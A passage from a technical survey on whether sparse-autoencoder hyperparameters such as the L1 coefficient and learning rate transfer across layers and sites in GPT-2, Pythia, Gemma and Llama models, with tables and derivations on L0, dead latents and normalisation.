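The two projects' results on learning rate also differ. Conmy's runs at lower rates ended with a higher L0 and no better loss recovered, so he kept 0.0012, slightly above the 0.001 he attributes to Anthropic. But he stopped those runs early, and most of his other runs used only about 245 million tokens, about 3% of what Bricken and colleagues used. A low learning rate needs many steps to show a benefit, so both results may be right for their own training lengths. If so, a learning rate doesn't transfer between short and long runs, even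 on models of the same size.

Results varied even on one-layer models. Nanda replicated Bricken and colleagues' work on his GELU model and found no dead latents, but more than half of the latents were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Almost all of these shared one encoder direction, which he could not interpret. Conmy trained two SAEs on the same model, and their L0 was less than a tenth of Nanda's.

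### What a one-layer sweep leaves out

A one-layer model has a single MLP, so a sweep there covers only one activation norm. The resulting λ suits that norm, but we can't tell from the sweep how λ should change when the norm does. The site matters too, because Bricken and colleagues read the MLP's neurons just after the ReLU, before the linear map that produces the MLP output. Activations there are never negative, while those in the residual stream and in either sublayer's output can be.

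Fidelity is also easier to achieve in a one-layer transformer, because the MLP's neurons affect the prediction almost linearly and there are no later layers for a reconstruction error to disturb. A setting chosen there for good loss recovered has not been tested against the compounding errors that occur in the middle of a deep model. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that this near-linearity could make their results less likely to generalise to multilayer models, though they were somewhat reassured by other groups' success with such models. They also leave open whether the best ratio of latents to dimensions stays constant as the model grows.

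One-layer sweeps are better suited to questions about optimisation, such as how to stop latents dying in the first thousand steps. Conmy's warmup has the same starting fraction and length as the one in Gemma Scope, which covers models with dozens of layers. The schedule worked on those models too, though it may not be the best one for them.

### One coefficient at twelve layers

Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, combined Conmy's warmup and the geometric median with ghost gradients. Ghost gradients, a technique from Anthropic, add a loss term that pushes dead latents towards the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Training an SAE with about 50,000 latents on 1 billion tokens had taken Bloom 20 hours. With the new procedure, he trained one with half as many latents on 300 million tokens in 3 hours and got similar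 results.

Bloom took his procedure from one-layer work but chose different hyperparameter values. His λ of 8 × 10⁻⁵ is 100 to 200 times smaller than Conmy's values of 0.008 to 0.016 (which belong to a different model and possibly a different scaling of the loss), and his learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ is a third of Conmy's. Bloom reused his own λ and learning rate at all 12 layers. His model card, *GPT2-Small-SAEs*, lists the same λ, learning rate, width of about 25,000 latents and number of tokens for the whole set.

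The table below shows Bloom's results by layer. Mean strength is his total latent activation divided by L0, or the average activation of an active latent.

| Layer | L0 | Mean strength | Variance explained | Live latents | Model loss with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.24 | 0.37 | 99.15% | 80.0% | 3.32 |
| 1 | 14.68 | 2.80 | 98.37% | 83.4% | 3.33 |
| 2 | 18.80 | 2.76 | 98.07% | 80.0% | 3.37 |
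| 3 | 25.75 | 2.91 | 96.97% | 86.3% | 3.48 |
| 4 | 33.14 | 2.72 | 95.77% | 97.7% | 3.44 |
| 5 | 43.61 | 2.49 | 94.90% | 99.7% | 3.45 |
| 6 | 49.68 | 2.74 | 93.90% | 100% | 3.44 |
| 7 | 57.29 | 2.41 | 93.08% | 100% | 3.45 |
| 8 | 65.47 | 2.56 | 92.57% | 100% | 3.45 |
| 9 | 71.10 | 2.79 | 92.05% | 100% | 3.45 |
| 10 | 53.79 | 4.00 | 91.12% | 100% | 3.52 |
| 11 | 59.16 | 4.57 | 93.30% | 100% | 3.57 |

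Without an SAE, GPT-2 small's loss is about 3.3. Bloom took activations at the input to each layer, so "layer 0" refers to the token and position embeddings, and "layer 1" refers to the output of the first layer.

λ did not transfer in the strict sense, because L0 is nearly six times higher at layer 9 than at layer 0. From layer 4 to layer 9, however, the loss with the SAE in place stays between 3.44 and 3.45 while L0 more than doubles, so one coefficient gave SAEs that preserved the model's predictions about equally well at those layers. Bloom thought it reasonable that more features would be active in later layers, and his spot checks suggested that the less sparse SAEs were still interpretable.

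Bloom expected the learning rate, λ and the number of training tokens to need tuning for another model or another part of the same one. He would have kept the architecture, except perhaps the width.

Ghost gradients don't explain the rise in the live-latent column from 80% at layer 0 to 100% at layer 6. Bloom discovered soon after publishing that his implementation of them had a bug and had not worked as intended. He concluded that the later layers had few dead latents because he had made the SAEs smaller. That leaves open why SAEs of the same width had dead latents at layer 0 but none at layer 6.

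The figures for model loss also hold only for sequences of up to 128 tokens. When Sam Marks evaluated the SAEs for layers 1 and 7, he matched Bloom's L0 but got a much higher model loss. Bloom had trained and evaluated on sequences of 128 tokens, and the reconstructions deteriorated sharply beyond that length. Marks could reproduce the results when he kept to 128 tokens. His own SAE for Pythia-70m, also trained on sequences of at most 128 tokens, did not deteriorate in this way. Commenters on Bloom's post suspected GPT-2's learned position embeddings, since Pythia encodes position in a way that extends better to longer texts. Conmy had also used 128 tokens, and described it as an accident left over from early testing. Sequence length rarely appears in lists of settings to tune, but training on 128 tokens was adequate for Pythia-70m and not for GPT-2 small.

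### Lang's explanation and its rivals

Georg Lang suggested to Bloom that activation size explains the rise in L0, and Bloom agreed. Activation norms in GPT-2 grow with depth, so by the λ/α effect derived in the previous section, a constant λ would encourage sparsity less strongly in later layers.

Marks's comment on loss scaling was a reply to Bloom. Marks understood Bloom's code to divide the squared error by the variance, which would give later layers a heavier penalty.

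A third reader quoted the line of code and asked about an unexpected square root in it. With the square root, the divisor is the length of each activation vector after subtracting the mean, rather than the variance, so activation size should have no effect.

If the activations grow with depth and nothing else about them changes, the three versions predict the following:

| Squared error in the loss | Penalty in later layers | L0 | Variance explained |
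|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided (Lang) | Lighter | Rises | Rises |
| Divided by variance (Marks) | Heavier | Falls | Falls |
| Divided by centred norm (quoted code) | Same | Same | Same |
| **Bloom's SAEs, layers 0 to 9** | | Rises | Falls |

A lighter penalty moves an SAE along its sparsity-fidelity curve, raising L0 and improving reconstruction. From layer 0 to layer 9, however, L0 rises at every step while the variance explained falls. Changing the penalty's weight in either direction cannot produce this pattern on its own, so later layers must differ in something other than size. When Bloom reported Lang's idea, he acknowledged that the variance explained still gets worse with depth.

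Dead latents can break the usual link between L0 and reconstruction, as they did in some of the Gemma-7B runs described earlier. They don't explain the results here, because the later layers have more live latents, which should improve reconstruction.

### Which loss fits the numbers

The first two rows of Bloom's results are a rough test of which loss was used. An average active latent is about 7.5 times stronger at layer 1 than at layer 0, so the activations probably grew by a similar factor. With an undivided squared error, the effective penalty at layer 1 would be roughly an eighth of its value at layer 0, and L0 would probably have risen sharply. In Anthropic's four-layer model, cutting λ to a fifth raised L0 on the residual stream more than ninefold. If the error were divided by the variance, L0 should have fallen steeply. In GPT-2, L0 rose by only 20%, which fits the quoted code's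 prediction that it stays nearly constant, although layer 0 contains only embeddings and is a poor stand-in for an ordinary layer.

The amount of unexplained variance gives a stronger test. Take the quoted divisor, together with the averaging over n dimensions that Marks reported. For one activation vector x, the loss is

$$\frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{n\,\|x-\bar{x}\|} + \lambda\|f\|_1.$$

Multiplying by n‖x − x̄‖ turns this into an ordinary squared error with an L1 coefficient of λn‖x − x̄‖. By the one-latent formula, each active latent falls short of its true value by half that coefficient. With λ = 8 × 10⁻⁵ and n = 768, the shortfall is

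$$\frac{\lambda n}{2}\,\|x-\bar{x}\| = 0.0307\,\|x-\bar{x}\|,$$

or about 3.1% of the vector's centred length, at every layer. If the active directions are roughly orthogonal, the squared shortfalls add up, and shrinkage alone leaves a share of the variance unexplained equal to

$$\text{FVU} \approx 0.0307^2 \times L_0 \approx 0.00094\,L_0.$$

This formula has no free parameter to adjust, so one can compare it directly with the results.

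| Layer | L0 | Unexplained variance, from shrinkage alone | Unexplained variance, reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.24 | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 14.68 | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 25.75 | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 43.61 | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| 7 | 57.29 | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| 9 | 71.10 | 6.7% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 53.79 | 5.1% | 8.9% |
| 11 | 59.16 | 5.6% | 6.7% |

The estimate is close at every layer except layer 10. Some agreement in the trend is expected because L0 and the unexplained variance both rise with depth, so any formula proportional to L0 would rise too. The agreement in magnitude is stronger evidence for the estimate.

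The other two losses don't come close to matching the layer 1 figures. The total activation at layer 1 is 41.04, spread over 14.68 latents, so if their directions are orthogonal, the reconstruction has a length of at least 41.04/√14.68, or about 10.7, before adding the decoder bias. With an undivided error, each latent would fall short by 0.031 in absolute terms, and shrinkage would leave only about 0.01% of the variance unexplained. The 1.6% actually left unexplained would then have to come entirely from features the SAE fails to represent. Dividing the error by the variance gives either almost no shrinkage or more than 100%, depending on whether the variance is averaged or summed over dimensions.

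This evidence is indirect. Bloom was revising his code during those weeks, so the quoted line may not be the version that trained the published SAEs. The calculation also assumes that each latent settles at its ideal value, but a real encoder is a single linear map followed by a ReLU and generally can't produce the ideal value for every input. On balance, the numbers suggest that the error was divided by the norm, in which case Lang's explanation doesn't apply to the SAEs that prompted it. It remains correct for codebases that use a plain squared error.

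Bloom's library, now called SAELens, later gained an option to rescale the inputs by Anthropic's convention, with the mean norm estimated from 1,000 batches.

### More features in later layers

If size is not responsible, the remaining possible explanation is the composition of the activations. Suppose a typical vector at layer 9 is a sum of many moderately strong features, while one at layer 1 is a sum of fewer features that each take up a larger share. With the quoted loss, a latent stays active if its feature exceeds about 3.1% of the vector's length, so more latents are active at layer 9. Each active latent is then reduced by that same 3.1% of the vector's length. As a result, L0 rises and the variance explained falls, a combination that no change in λ could produce.

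The latent frequencies in Bloom's training report, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, are consistent with this. The main peak of their distribution moves towards more frequent activation with each layer, and after layer 5 there are no longer any "dense" latents, which are active on a large share of tokens. The rise in L0 therefore comes from the bulk of the latents and not from a few that are nearly always on. On average, a live latent is active on about one token in 1,600 at layer 0 and one in 350 at layer 9.

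A commenter also noted that reconstructions in later layers are shorter relative to the original activations. Under Lang's explanation they should be relatively longer, because a fixed amount of shrinkage matters less to a strong feature. However, a reconstruction that misses 8% of the variance will tend to be short whatever the reason, so this shortening largely reflects the fall in variance explained.

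L0 measures how many latents are active per token, which is a separate question from whether the SAE is wide enough. In his training report, Bloom took the rise in L0 and total activation, together with the disappearance of dense latents, as a possible sign that later layers need larger SAEs. Those layers also lack dead latents, but an SAE can use all its latents without being too small. If shrinkage causes most of the error at layer 9, extra width would help less than a method that avoids shrinkage. The commenter proposed varying the width to see whether it closes the gap between layers. Another test would be to apply Wright and Sharkey's correction for shrinkage from the previous section. If the estimate above is right, the correction should recover a good part of the missing variance at layer 9 and much less at layer 1, without changing L0 at either.

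Differences in norm within a layer could still matter. The quoted divisor weights long and short vectors equally in the loss, but the encoder adds the same bias to both, so a long vector activates more latents than a short one with the same composition. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) introduces encoders that score inputs partly by cosine similarity, which ignores length. These learned human-recognisable concepts far more often than standard encoders, and reweighting the loss to equalise gradients barely reduced the difference. If norms vary more within GPT-2's deeper layers, this could add to the rise in L0 even with a perfectly balanced loss.

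Bloom's set doesn't show whether 8 × 10⁻⁵ was a good choice at each layer, because it has only one SAE per layer and so only one point on each sparsity-fidelity curve. This value gives L0 = 12 on the embeddings and 71 at layer 9. It might be close to the best at both, if the embeddings really do contain fewer features, or it might equally be too high at one and too low at the other.

### MLP outputs in the same model

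*Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*, a forum post by Fengyuan Hu, covers the same model at a different site and with a different codebase. Hu trained SAEs on the MLP outputs of all GPT-2 layers at once, each with 16 latents per dimension, or 12,288 in total. The two baseline runs used λ values of 0.00107 and 0.00096, close to the default of 0.001 in the AI Safety Foundation's *SAE loss* code, which adds an L1 penalty to a squared error. Within a run, L0 was on the order of 100 in some layers and 10 in others.

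The spread is larger than Bloom's. Lang's mechanism should apply here because the loss doesn't divide by the norm, and Hu gives essentially the same explanation. In Anthropic's four-layer model, L0 on the MLP fell tenfold when λ rose from 2 to 10. If GPT-2 responds similarly, a fivefold difference in norm between layers could explain all of the variation Hu saw, even if the layers contain the same number of features.

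However, Hu's evidence for the link to norms is weaker than it looks. Across layers of the baseline runs, total latent activation rose roughly in line with the mean input norm, though the linear fit was poor. Latent activations scale with the input, so their total would rise this way even if λ transferred perfectly. A plot of L0 against the norm would be informative, because L0 stays constant under perfect transfer and rises only if the penalty has become lighter.

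The two baselines also do little to separate the effect of λ from that of the learning rate, because their coefficients differ by about 11% while their learning rates, 0.00063 and 0.000056, differ by a factor of 11. Both runs showed the rough link between norm and total activation, so the link doesn't seem to depend on one particular learning rate.

Hu's modified SAE, described in the previous section, removed that link but converged more slowly and had a slightly higher reconstruction error after 200 million training examples. It appeared to affect the model's loss about as much as the baseline did, but their L0 values initially differed by up to a factor of two, which a commenter said was enough to change reconstruction quality considerably. Hu then compared the two designs at layer 5, where their L0 nearly matched, and still saw no difference, though this check covered only one layer in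 one pair of runs. The new design also changes the scale of the loss, so its coefficients (0.00004 and 0.0001) can't be compared with the baselines'.

### A narrow range on Othello-GPT

The SAEs for GPT-2 all trained successfully, even where λ may have been a poor fit, though a bad value can make training fail. A researcher who trained SAEs on Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, found that training collapsed unless the sparsity coefficient was in a narrow range. The collapsed SAEs either explained none of the variance or had no active latents.

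The report doesn't give figures for the range. Both outcomes also sound like the result of a penalty that is too strong, since an SAE with no active latents explains no variance. A penalty that is too weak would normally leave many latents active and give a good reconstruction. The researcher may therefore have found a sharp upper limit more than a narrow working range. A second team trained SAEs on a middle layer of the same model with several widths and L1 coefficients and got very similar results to the first, so some range of values evidently worked.

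A sharp upper limit on the coefficient λ would still be a problem for anyone who copies λ from one layer to another. If the squared error isn't normalized, moving to a layer where the activations are a third as long has the same effect as tripling λ, which could be enough to cross the limit.

One-layer models are still a common starting point. The worked example in Decode Research's current SAELens guide trains a sparse autoencoder on the MLP output of a one-layer model of children's stories for 30,000 steps, or about 123 million tokens. It uses no learning-rate warmup, although Conmy had ranked warmup third, and instead raises the L1 penalty gradually over the first 5% of training.

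## Sweeps across layers and sites in larger open models

Bloom's GPT-2 set has only one SAE per layer, so it can't show whether some layers would have done better with a different coefficient. Testing that requires training SAEs with several coefficients at each location. Rajamanoharan and colleagues did this to compare ordinary and Gated SAEs, at all three sites in five layers of Pythia-2.8B and four layers of Gemma-7B. Teams that later released SAEs for every layer of Llama and Gemma models scaled the activations, then used most of the same settings throughout each model.

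### One coefficient across Pythia-2.8B

Each Pythia run used about 1.6 billion activations and each Gemma run about 1.2 billion. Most of the Gated SAEs had 131,072 latents, and the ordinary SAEs had 50% more to make up for the extra compute that a Gated training step needs. On Pythia's residual stream, early runs left so many latents dead that the team cut both widths to a quarter for most runs, so width did not carry over between sites. For attention outputs, the team read activations at the same point as Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues did in their work on attention SAEs. Gemma Scope later used this point too.

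The table gives L0 for the ordinary SAEs on Pythia-2.8B. The coefficient, the learning rate (0.001) and the width are constant within each row, and a dash means the paper lists no such run.

| Site | λ | Width | Layer 4 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 196,608 | 17.6 | 16.1 | 14.6 | 13.6 | 12.5 |
| Attention | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 196,608 | 62.1 | 75.0 | 63.0 | 52.0 | 91.9 |
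| MLP | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 196,608 | 20.0 | – | 35.9 | 20.6 | – |
| MLP | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 196,608 | – | 77.8 | 54.9 | – | 37.0 |
| Residual | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 49,152 | 28.1 | 52.1 | 42.7 | 33.4 | 21.0 |

On attention outputs, λ nearly transfers in the strict sense. At 8 × 10⁻⁵, L0 stays between 12.5 and 17.6 from layer 4 to layer 28. L0 varies more across layers at 3 × 10⁻⁵. Layer 28 has the lowest L0 of the five layers at 8 × 10⁻⁵ but the highest at 3 × 10⁻⁵, so no single correction factor for that layer would match its L0 to the others at both coefficients.

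L0 varies more across layers for MLP outputs. At 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, L0 at layer 16 is nearly twice that at layers 4 and 20. At 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, the gap between layers 16 and 20 is wider, with L0 at 79.8 and 25.4 respectively.

Similar L0 values at two layers are poor evidence that one coefficient suits both. On the residual stream, L0 rises and then falls again across layers, so it is fairly similar at layers 4 and 28. But at layer 4, 97% of the latents are alive and the SAE raises the model's loss by 0.15, compared with 20% and 1.27 at layer 28.

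### The coefficient each place needs

Layers and sites can also be compared by the λ that gives the same L0 at each. This is informative because Rajamanoharan and colleagues divided the squared error by the mean activation norm only for the ordinary SAEs, and did not mention a matching change to the L1 term. By the scaling argument given earlier, the required λ should grow in proportion to activation size for Gated SAEs but should not depend on it for ordinary SAEs.

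The next table gives the estimated coefficient for an L0 of 40, interpolated between the nearest runs on logarithmic axes. The estimate for ordinary SAEs on the residual stream at layer 16 required slight extrapolation. Values are in units of 10⁻⁵ for ordinary SAEs and 10⁻⁴ for Gated SAEs.

| Site | SAE | Layer 4 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 28 | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
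| Attention | Ordinary | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| Attention | Gated | 5.8 | 8.1 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| MLP | Ordinary | 2.1 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| MLP | Gated | 5.1 | 9.4 | 8.8 | 8.9 | 10.9 | 2.1 |
| Residual | Ordinary | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Residual | Gated | 11.4 | 23.5 | 28.8 | 39.1 | 55.2 | 4.9 |

The results on the residual stream largely match the scaling argument's prediction. Without the division, the coefficient has to rise at every step, almost fivefold in all. With it, the coefficient no longer rises steadily and varies by a factor of about two. The division makes little difference on attention outputs, where the coefficient already varied little, and none on MLP outputs. Over all 15 places, the division reduces the ratio of the highest coefficient to the lowest from about 11 to about 4, though the SAEs on the residual stream are narrower,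 which makes the sites harder to compare.

The sites may differ because of how a transformer is structured. Attention and MLP sublayers receive a normalised copy of the residual stream, so the size of their output depends mainly on their own weights. The residual stream accumulates the outputs of earlier layers and tends to grow with depth.

If the two kinds of SAE respond to the penalty in the same way, the table can also be used to estimate the norms. Multiplying the ordinary loss by the mean norm N gives the Gated form of the loss with coefficient λN, so N is the Gated coefficient divided by the ordinary one. This ratio is between 14 and 18 on attention outputs and between 22 and 46 on MLP outputs, but rises from about 70 to about 520 on the residual stream.

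Measuring the residual-stream norms would show whether the printed divisor is right. These figures imply that the norms grow sevenfold between layers 4 and 28 if it is, but only 2.7-fold if the code divided by the mean squared norm, because the ratio would then equal N². Both estimates are rough because many of the ordinary SAEs' latents at the later layers were dead, and because a Gated SAE applies its penalty to only part of the encoder.

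After the division, a spread of about two remains on both MLP outputs and the residual stream. It could come from differences in the composition of the activations or from dead latents, which appear much more clearly in the Gemma-7B results.

### Dead latents in the Gemma-7B sweeps

The paper lists ordinary SAEs trained with λ = 3 × 10⁻⁵ and a learning rate of 0.00075 at all three sites in three layers. Each cell gives L0, followed by the share of latents still alive.

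| Site | Layer 6 | Layer 13 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 54.6 (99.7%) | 68.8 (99.2%) | 50.3 (96.5%) |
| MLP | 15.3 (15.4%) | 80.8 (73.3%) | 56.8 (96.9%) |
| Residual | 25.4 (38.9%) | 29.0 (8.6%) | 39.1 (35.6%) |

L0 is fairly even across the attention row, where nearly all latents survived. It also looks fairly even across the residual row, but those SAEs had lost most of their latents.

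How well the coefficient λ transfers between sites depends on its value. At layer 20, λ = 5 × 10⁻⁵ gives an L0 of 25.1 on the attention output, 26.0 on the MLP output and 27.8 on the residual stream (the last with a slightly higher learning rate). With λ = 10⁻⁵, the L0 values are 329.7, 321.1 and 124.8, respectively. Across the six combinations of layer and site with comparable runs at this lower λ, L0 ranges from 57.3 on the residual stream at layer 6 to 610.0 on the MLP output at layer 13.

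The three closely matched SAEs at layer 20 raise the model's loss by 0.005 on the attention output, 0.026 on the MLP output and 0.49 on the residual stream. Choosing λ to reach the same delta loss everywhere would therefore require very different levels of sparsity.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues list three lessons from these sweeps. First, they could see little pattern to which runs had many dead latents. Second, resampling dead latents made sweeps difficult because it raised both L0 and loss recovered. Third, training converged sooner than they expected, and loss curves levelled off after just over a billion tokens. They also found that shuffling activations mattered for Pythia, with its 2,048-token sequences, whereas Conmy's one-layer runs on 128-token sequences had done well without it.

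They attribute the sparsity-fidelity curves that do not rise steadily to these training difficulties. On the residual stream at layer 13, an ordinary SAE with an L0 of 101.3 recovered 97.8% of the loss, while a sparser one with an L0 of 29.5 recovered 98.7%. Only 4.6% of the first SAE's latents were alive, compared with 65% of the second's. Lowering λ does not always raise L0, either. At layer 6, lowering λ from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁶ in five steps gave L0 values of 25.4, 29.8, 57.3, 29.8, 40.0 and 69.2.

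Repeated runs show how much of this is chance. The Gemma-7B tables contain several groups of Gated SAEs with identical listed settings. In the four groups where nearly all latents survived, L0 agreed to within 5%. For example, two runs on the MLP output at layer 13 gave 36.0 and 36.1. In three other groups, at least one run had lost more than a third of its latents, and L0 differed by factors of 1.5, 2 and 8. The largest difference was on the residual stream at layer 6, where two runs gave 95.2 and 801.3. A few other rows with very low coefficients list negative L0 values, which are impossible, so results at that end of the sweep deserve less weight.

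The same tables help explain why the team saw no effect of the learning rate on the curve. They contain 14 pairs of ordinary SAEs that differ only in learning rate (0.001 or 0.00075). In the two pairs where more than 95% of latents survived in both runs, L0 differed by 3% and 6%. In the others it differed by up to a factor of eight, but neither rate consistently gave the higher L0. The lower rate kept more latents alive in 10 pairs and the higher rate in four. In 13 of the 14 pairs, the run with more live latents recovered more of the loss. A small change in learning rate seems to matter mostly through its effect on latent death, which is close to random. The Gated SAEs all used the one-layer value of 0.0003.

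Layer 27, the last in Gemma-7B, was difficult at every site. On MLP outputs, no ordinary SAE kept more than 1.8% of its latents. The Gated SAEs kept between 3.5% and 6.1%, though they recovered at least 94% of the loss. On attention outputs, loss recovered was an unreliable measure. One SAE whose L0 rounds to zero scored 122%, because replacing the activations lowered the model's loss from 2.54 to 2.43. The team traced this to a mismatch between their text and Gemma's training data that let even a constant vector at this site improve predictions. A perfect reconstruction would score 100%, so a higher score at this site does not mean a better SAE.

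The paper's sparsity-fidelity curves have no error bars. In the conference version, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues explain that error bars would have taken too much compute and suggest judging the noise by how smooth the curves are. By that test, Gemma-7B's residual stream is noisy, so a twofold difference between two runs there is little evidence of a difference between the layers unless both SAEs kept their latents alive.

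### One learning rate for Llama-3.1-8B

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) trained 256 SAEs and transcoders on Llama-3.1-8B. Each of the 32 layers got SAEs at the three usual sites and a transcoder, which predicts an MLP's output from its input, all in two widths of about 32,000 and 128,000 latents. The peak learning rate was 8 × 10⁻⁴ everywhere, with a warmup over the first 10,000 steps and a decline to zero over the last fifth of training.

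To keep the settings consistent, He and colleagues multiplied the activations at each position by a constant that made their mean norm √4,096, or 64. Their SAEs are TopK, so there was no sparsity coefficient to transfer. The residual-stream SAEs they examined most closely all kept 50 latents per token.

Results still differed across layers when L0 and the learning rate were fixed. The rise in the model's loss is roughly 0.09 to 0.21 at layer 7, 0.16 to 0.28 at layer 15, and 0.30 to 0.54 at layer 23, in plots that also include ordinary SAEs for comparison. Explained variance is no worse at layer 23 than at layer 7. The team did not try a range of learning rates on the later layers, so these results don't show whether the larger rise there comes from a poor learning rate or from the model being more sensitive to changes in those activations.

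He and colleagues also report that residual-stream SAEs generally did better than those at other sites on sparsity, explained variance and delta loss. The delta-loss result is surprising because in the Pythia and Gemma-7B tables, residual-stream SAEs raise the loss far more than MLP or attention SAEs with a similar L0, and Gemma Scope found the same ordering. The explained-variance result may be partly due to how He and colleagues define the metric. They divide the squared error by the squared length of the activation, not by its variance around the mean, so a site with a large mean activation scores well even if the SAE captures little besides the mean. That can't explain the delta-loss result, and the ordering found in the three other models seems safer to expect because it is the same in all three.

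A layer 15 SAE handled text beyond its training length better than Bloom's GPT-2 small SAEs, which deteriorated past the 128 tokens they were trained on. Bloom and colleagues trained the layer 15 SAE on sequences of 1,024 tokens and tested it on documents of 8,192. In the last 1,024 positions, its reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and its L0 had risen from 50 to 55.

Lieberum and colleagues measured how the error changes with position in a sequence at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. On attention outputs it rises quickly and is almost flat after 100 tokens. On the residual stream it levels off more slowly, and on MLP outputs it peaks around the tenth token and declines slightly. Training on short sequences therefore leaves out more of the activations an SAE will be used on for the residual stream than for attention outputs.

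### Bandwidth and learning rate in Gemma Scope

Gemma Scope used one bandwidth, 0.001, and one learning rate, 7 × 10⁻⁵, for every run. The sweeps used to choose that bandwidth had inputs scaled to a mean squared norm of 1, and a shared bandwidth would probably have failed on raw activations.

A rough calculation shows why. At the start of training, each encoder direction has length one and each threshold is 0.001. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so the dot product of a unit-norm activation with a random direction has a standard deviation of about 1/√2304, or 0.021. A window of width 0.001 around the threshold then contains about 1.9% of tokens, or 78 of the 4,096 in a batch, and only these tokens contribute to the threshold's gradient.

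| Activation length | Tokens in the window, per batch of 4,096 | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times longer | 0.8 | Almost half of the batches give the threshold no gradient |
| As scaled in Gemma Scope | 78 | – |
| 100 times shorter | About 4,000 | Most tokens in the window are far from the threshold |

The first and last rows assume that the threshold changes in proportion to the activations. On very long activations, the bandwidth is effectively too small, so the SAE does not become sparse. On very short ones, it is too large, so the SAE becomes sparse but reconstructs worse than it could. Without input rescaling, the same bandwidth can cause both failures in the same model.

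Correcting for activation size can change an SAE's L0 without improving its sparsity-fidelity curve. Lieberum and colleagues applied SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to the instruction-tuned version, which has been trained further to follow requests. Rescaling the tuned model's activations to match the base model's average norm lowered L0 but made the curve very slightly worse.

### Five coefficients at each place

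Lieberum and colleagues normalised the inputs but still used more than one λ. They released more than 2,000 SAEs for 431 combinations of model, layer, site and width, or about five sparsity levels per combination. They did this partly because users want a choice. A sweep also removes the need to predict L0 at each layer and site, because one can train with several coefficients and pick the SAE with a suitable L0.

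Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. For one layer and site of Gemma 2 9B, 8 billion tokens of activations take up about 100 tebibytes. They note that generating activations during training would be more attractive if the exact hyperparameter combinations were known in advance. They preferred to store the activations so that they could sweep sparsity separately from the other settings and retrain SAEs whenever they wanted. Several training jobs with different sparsity coefficients could then read the same data from a shared server, so the whole sweep shared the disk reads.

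The resulting curves are much more regular than those for Gemma-7B. Lieberum and colleagues plot fidelity against L0 for layers spread evenly through Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at all three sites, and describe performance as consistent and smoothly varying. FVU is about the same at all three sites in the middle layers, so by that measure the shared learning rate and bandwidth did not obviously favour one site. Delta loss is higher on the residual stream, but it would probably be higher there even with ideal settings.

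It is tempting to credit the smoother curves to normalisation, but several other things changed between the two projects:

| | Ordinary SAEs on Gemma-7B | Gemma Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Error divided by mean norm | Inputs scaled to a mean squared norm of 1 |
| Activation function | ReLU | JumpReLU |
| Penalty | L1 | L0, phased in over 10,000 steps |
| Learning rate | 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻³ | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
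| Training tokens | 1.2 billion | 4 to 16 billion |

Using a learning rate less than a tenth as high and introducing the penalty gradually should both reduce latent death, which caused much of the irregularity in the earlier sweeps. The ordinary SAEs on Gemma-7B already corrected for activation size, and the Gated SAEs, which did not, were still more regular at many places. Normalisation was probably necessary for sharing the bandwidth, but it is much less certain that it made the curves smoother.

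### The same values for Gemma 3

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It kept the bandwidth of 0.001, the learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵, the batch size of 4,096 and the initial threshold of 0.001 for all training runs, and scaled the inputs in the same way. The same values have now produced SAEs for two generations of Gemma and for models that differ a hundredfold in size.

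McDougall and colleagues changed the sparsity settings from one release to the next but kept the optimiser settings the same. They replaced the plain L0 penalty with one that steers each SAE towards a chosen L0, and lengthened the sparsity warmup from 10,000 to 50,000 steps.

They also used normalisation for a new setting. After ordinary training, they fine-tuned a few of the SAEs on two goals at once: a low reconstruction error, and predictions close to those of the unmodified model. The second goal uses the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. These two quantities have different sizes at different layers, so a fixed weight between them would face the same problem as λ. The loss is

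$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\text{KL}}{1+\beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL} + 10^{-8}},$$

where MSE is the reconstruction error, β is the weight that the user chooses, and training treats α as a constant. If we ignore the tiny 10⁻⁸, the gradient is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{MSE}}{1+\beta}\left(\frac{\nabla\text{MSE}}{\text{MSE}} + \beta\,\frac{\nabla\text{KL}}{\text{KL}}\right).$$

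Each term in the brackets is a relative change. At β = 1, a 1% reduction in the reconstruction error counts as much as a 1% reduction in the KL divergence, however large either is. One reason McDougall and colleagues give for this design is that it makes hyperparameters easier to select across layers, widths and sparsity targets. β means the same thing in each case, though the best balance between the two goals could still differ from layer to layer.

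### Shared values and best values

One could argue from these suites that transfer is a serious problem. Without a correction for size, the coefficient for a given L0 varied about elevenfold within Pythia-2.8B. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had to change the width at one site, and Gemma Scope still needed about five coefficients at each place. One could also argue that normalisation has solved much of the problem, since hundreds of combinations of layer, site and width now share a learning rate and a bandwidth with no reported collapse.

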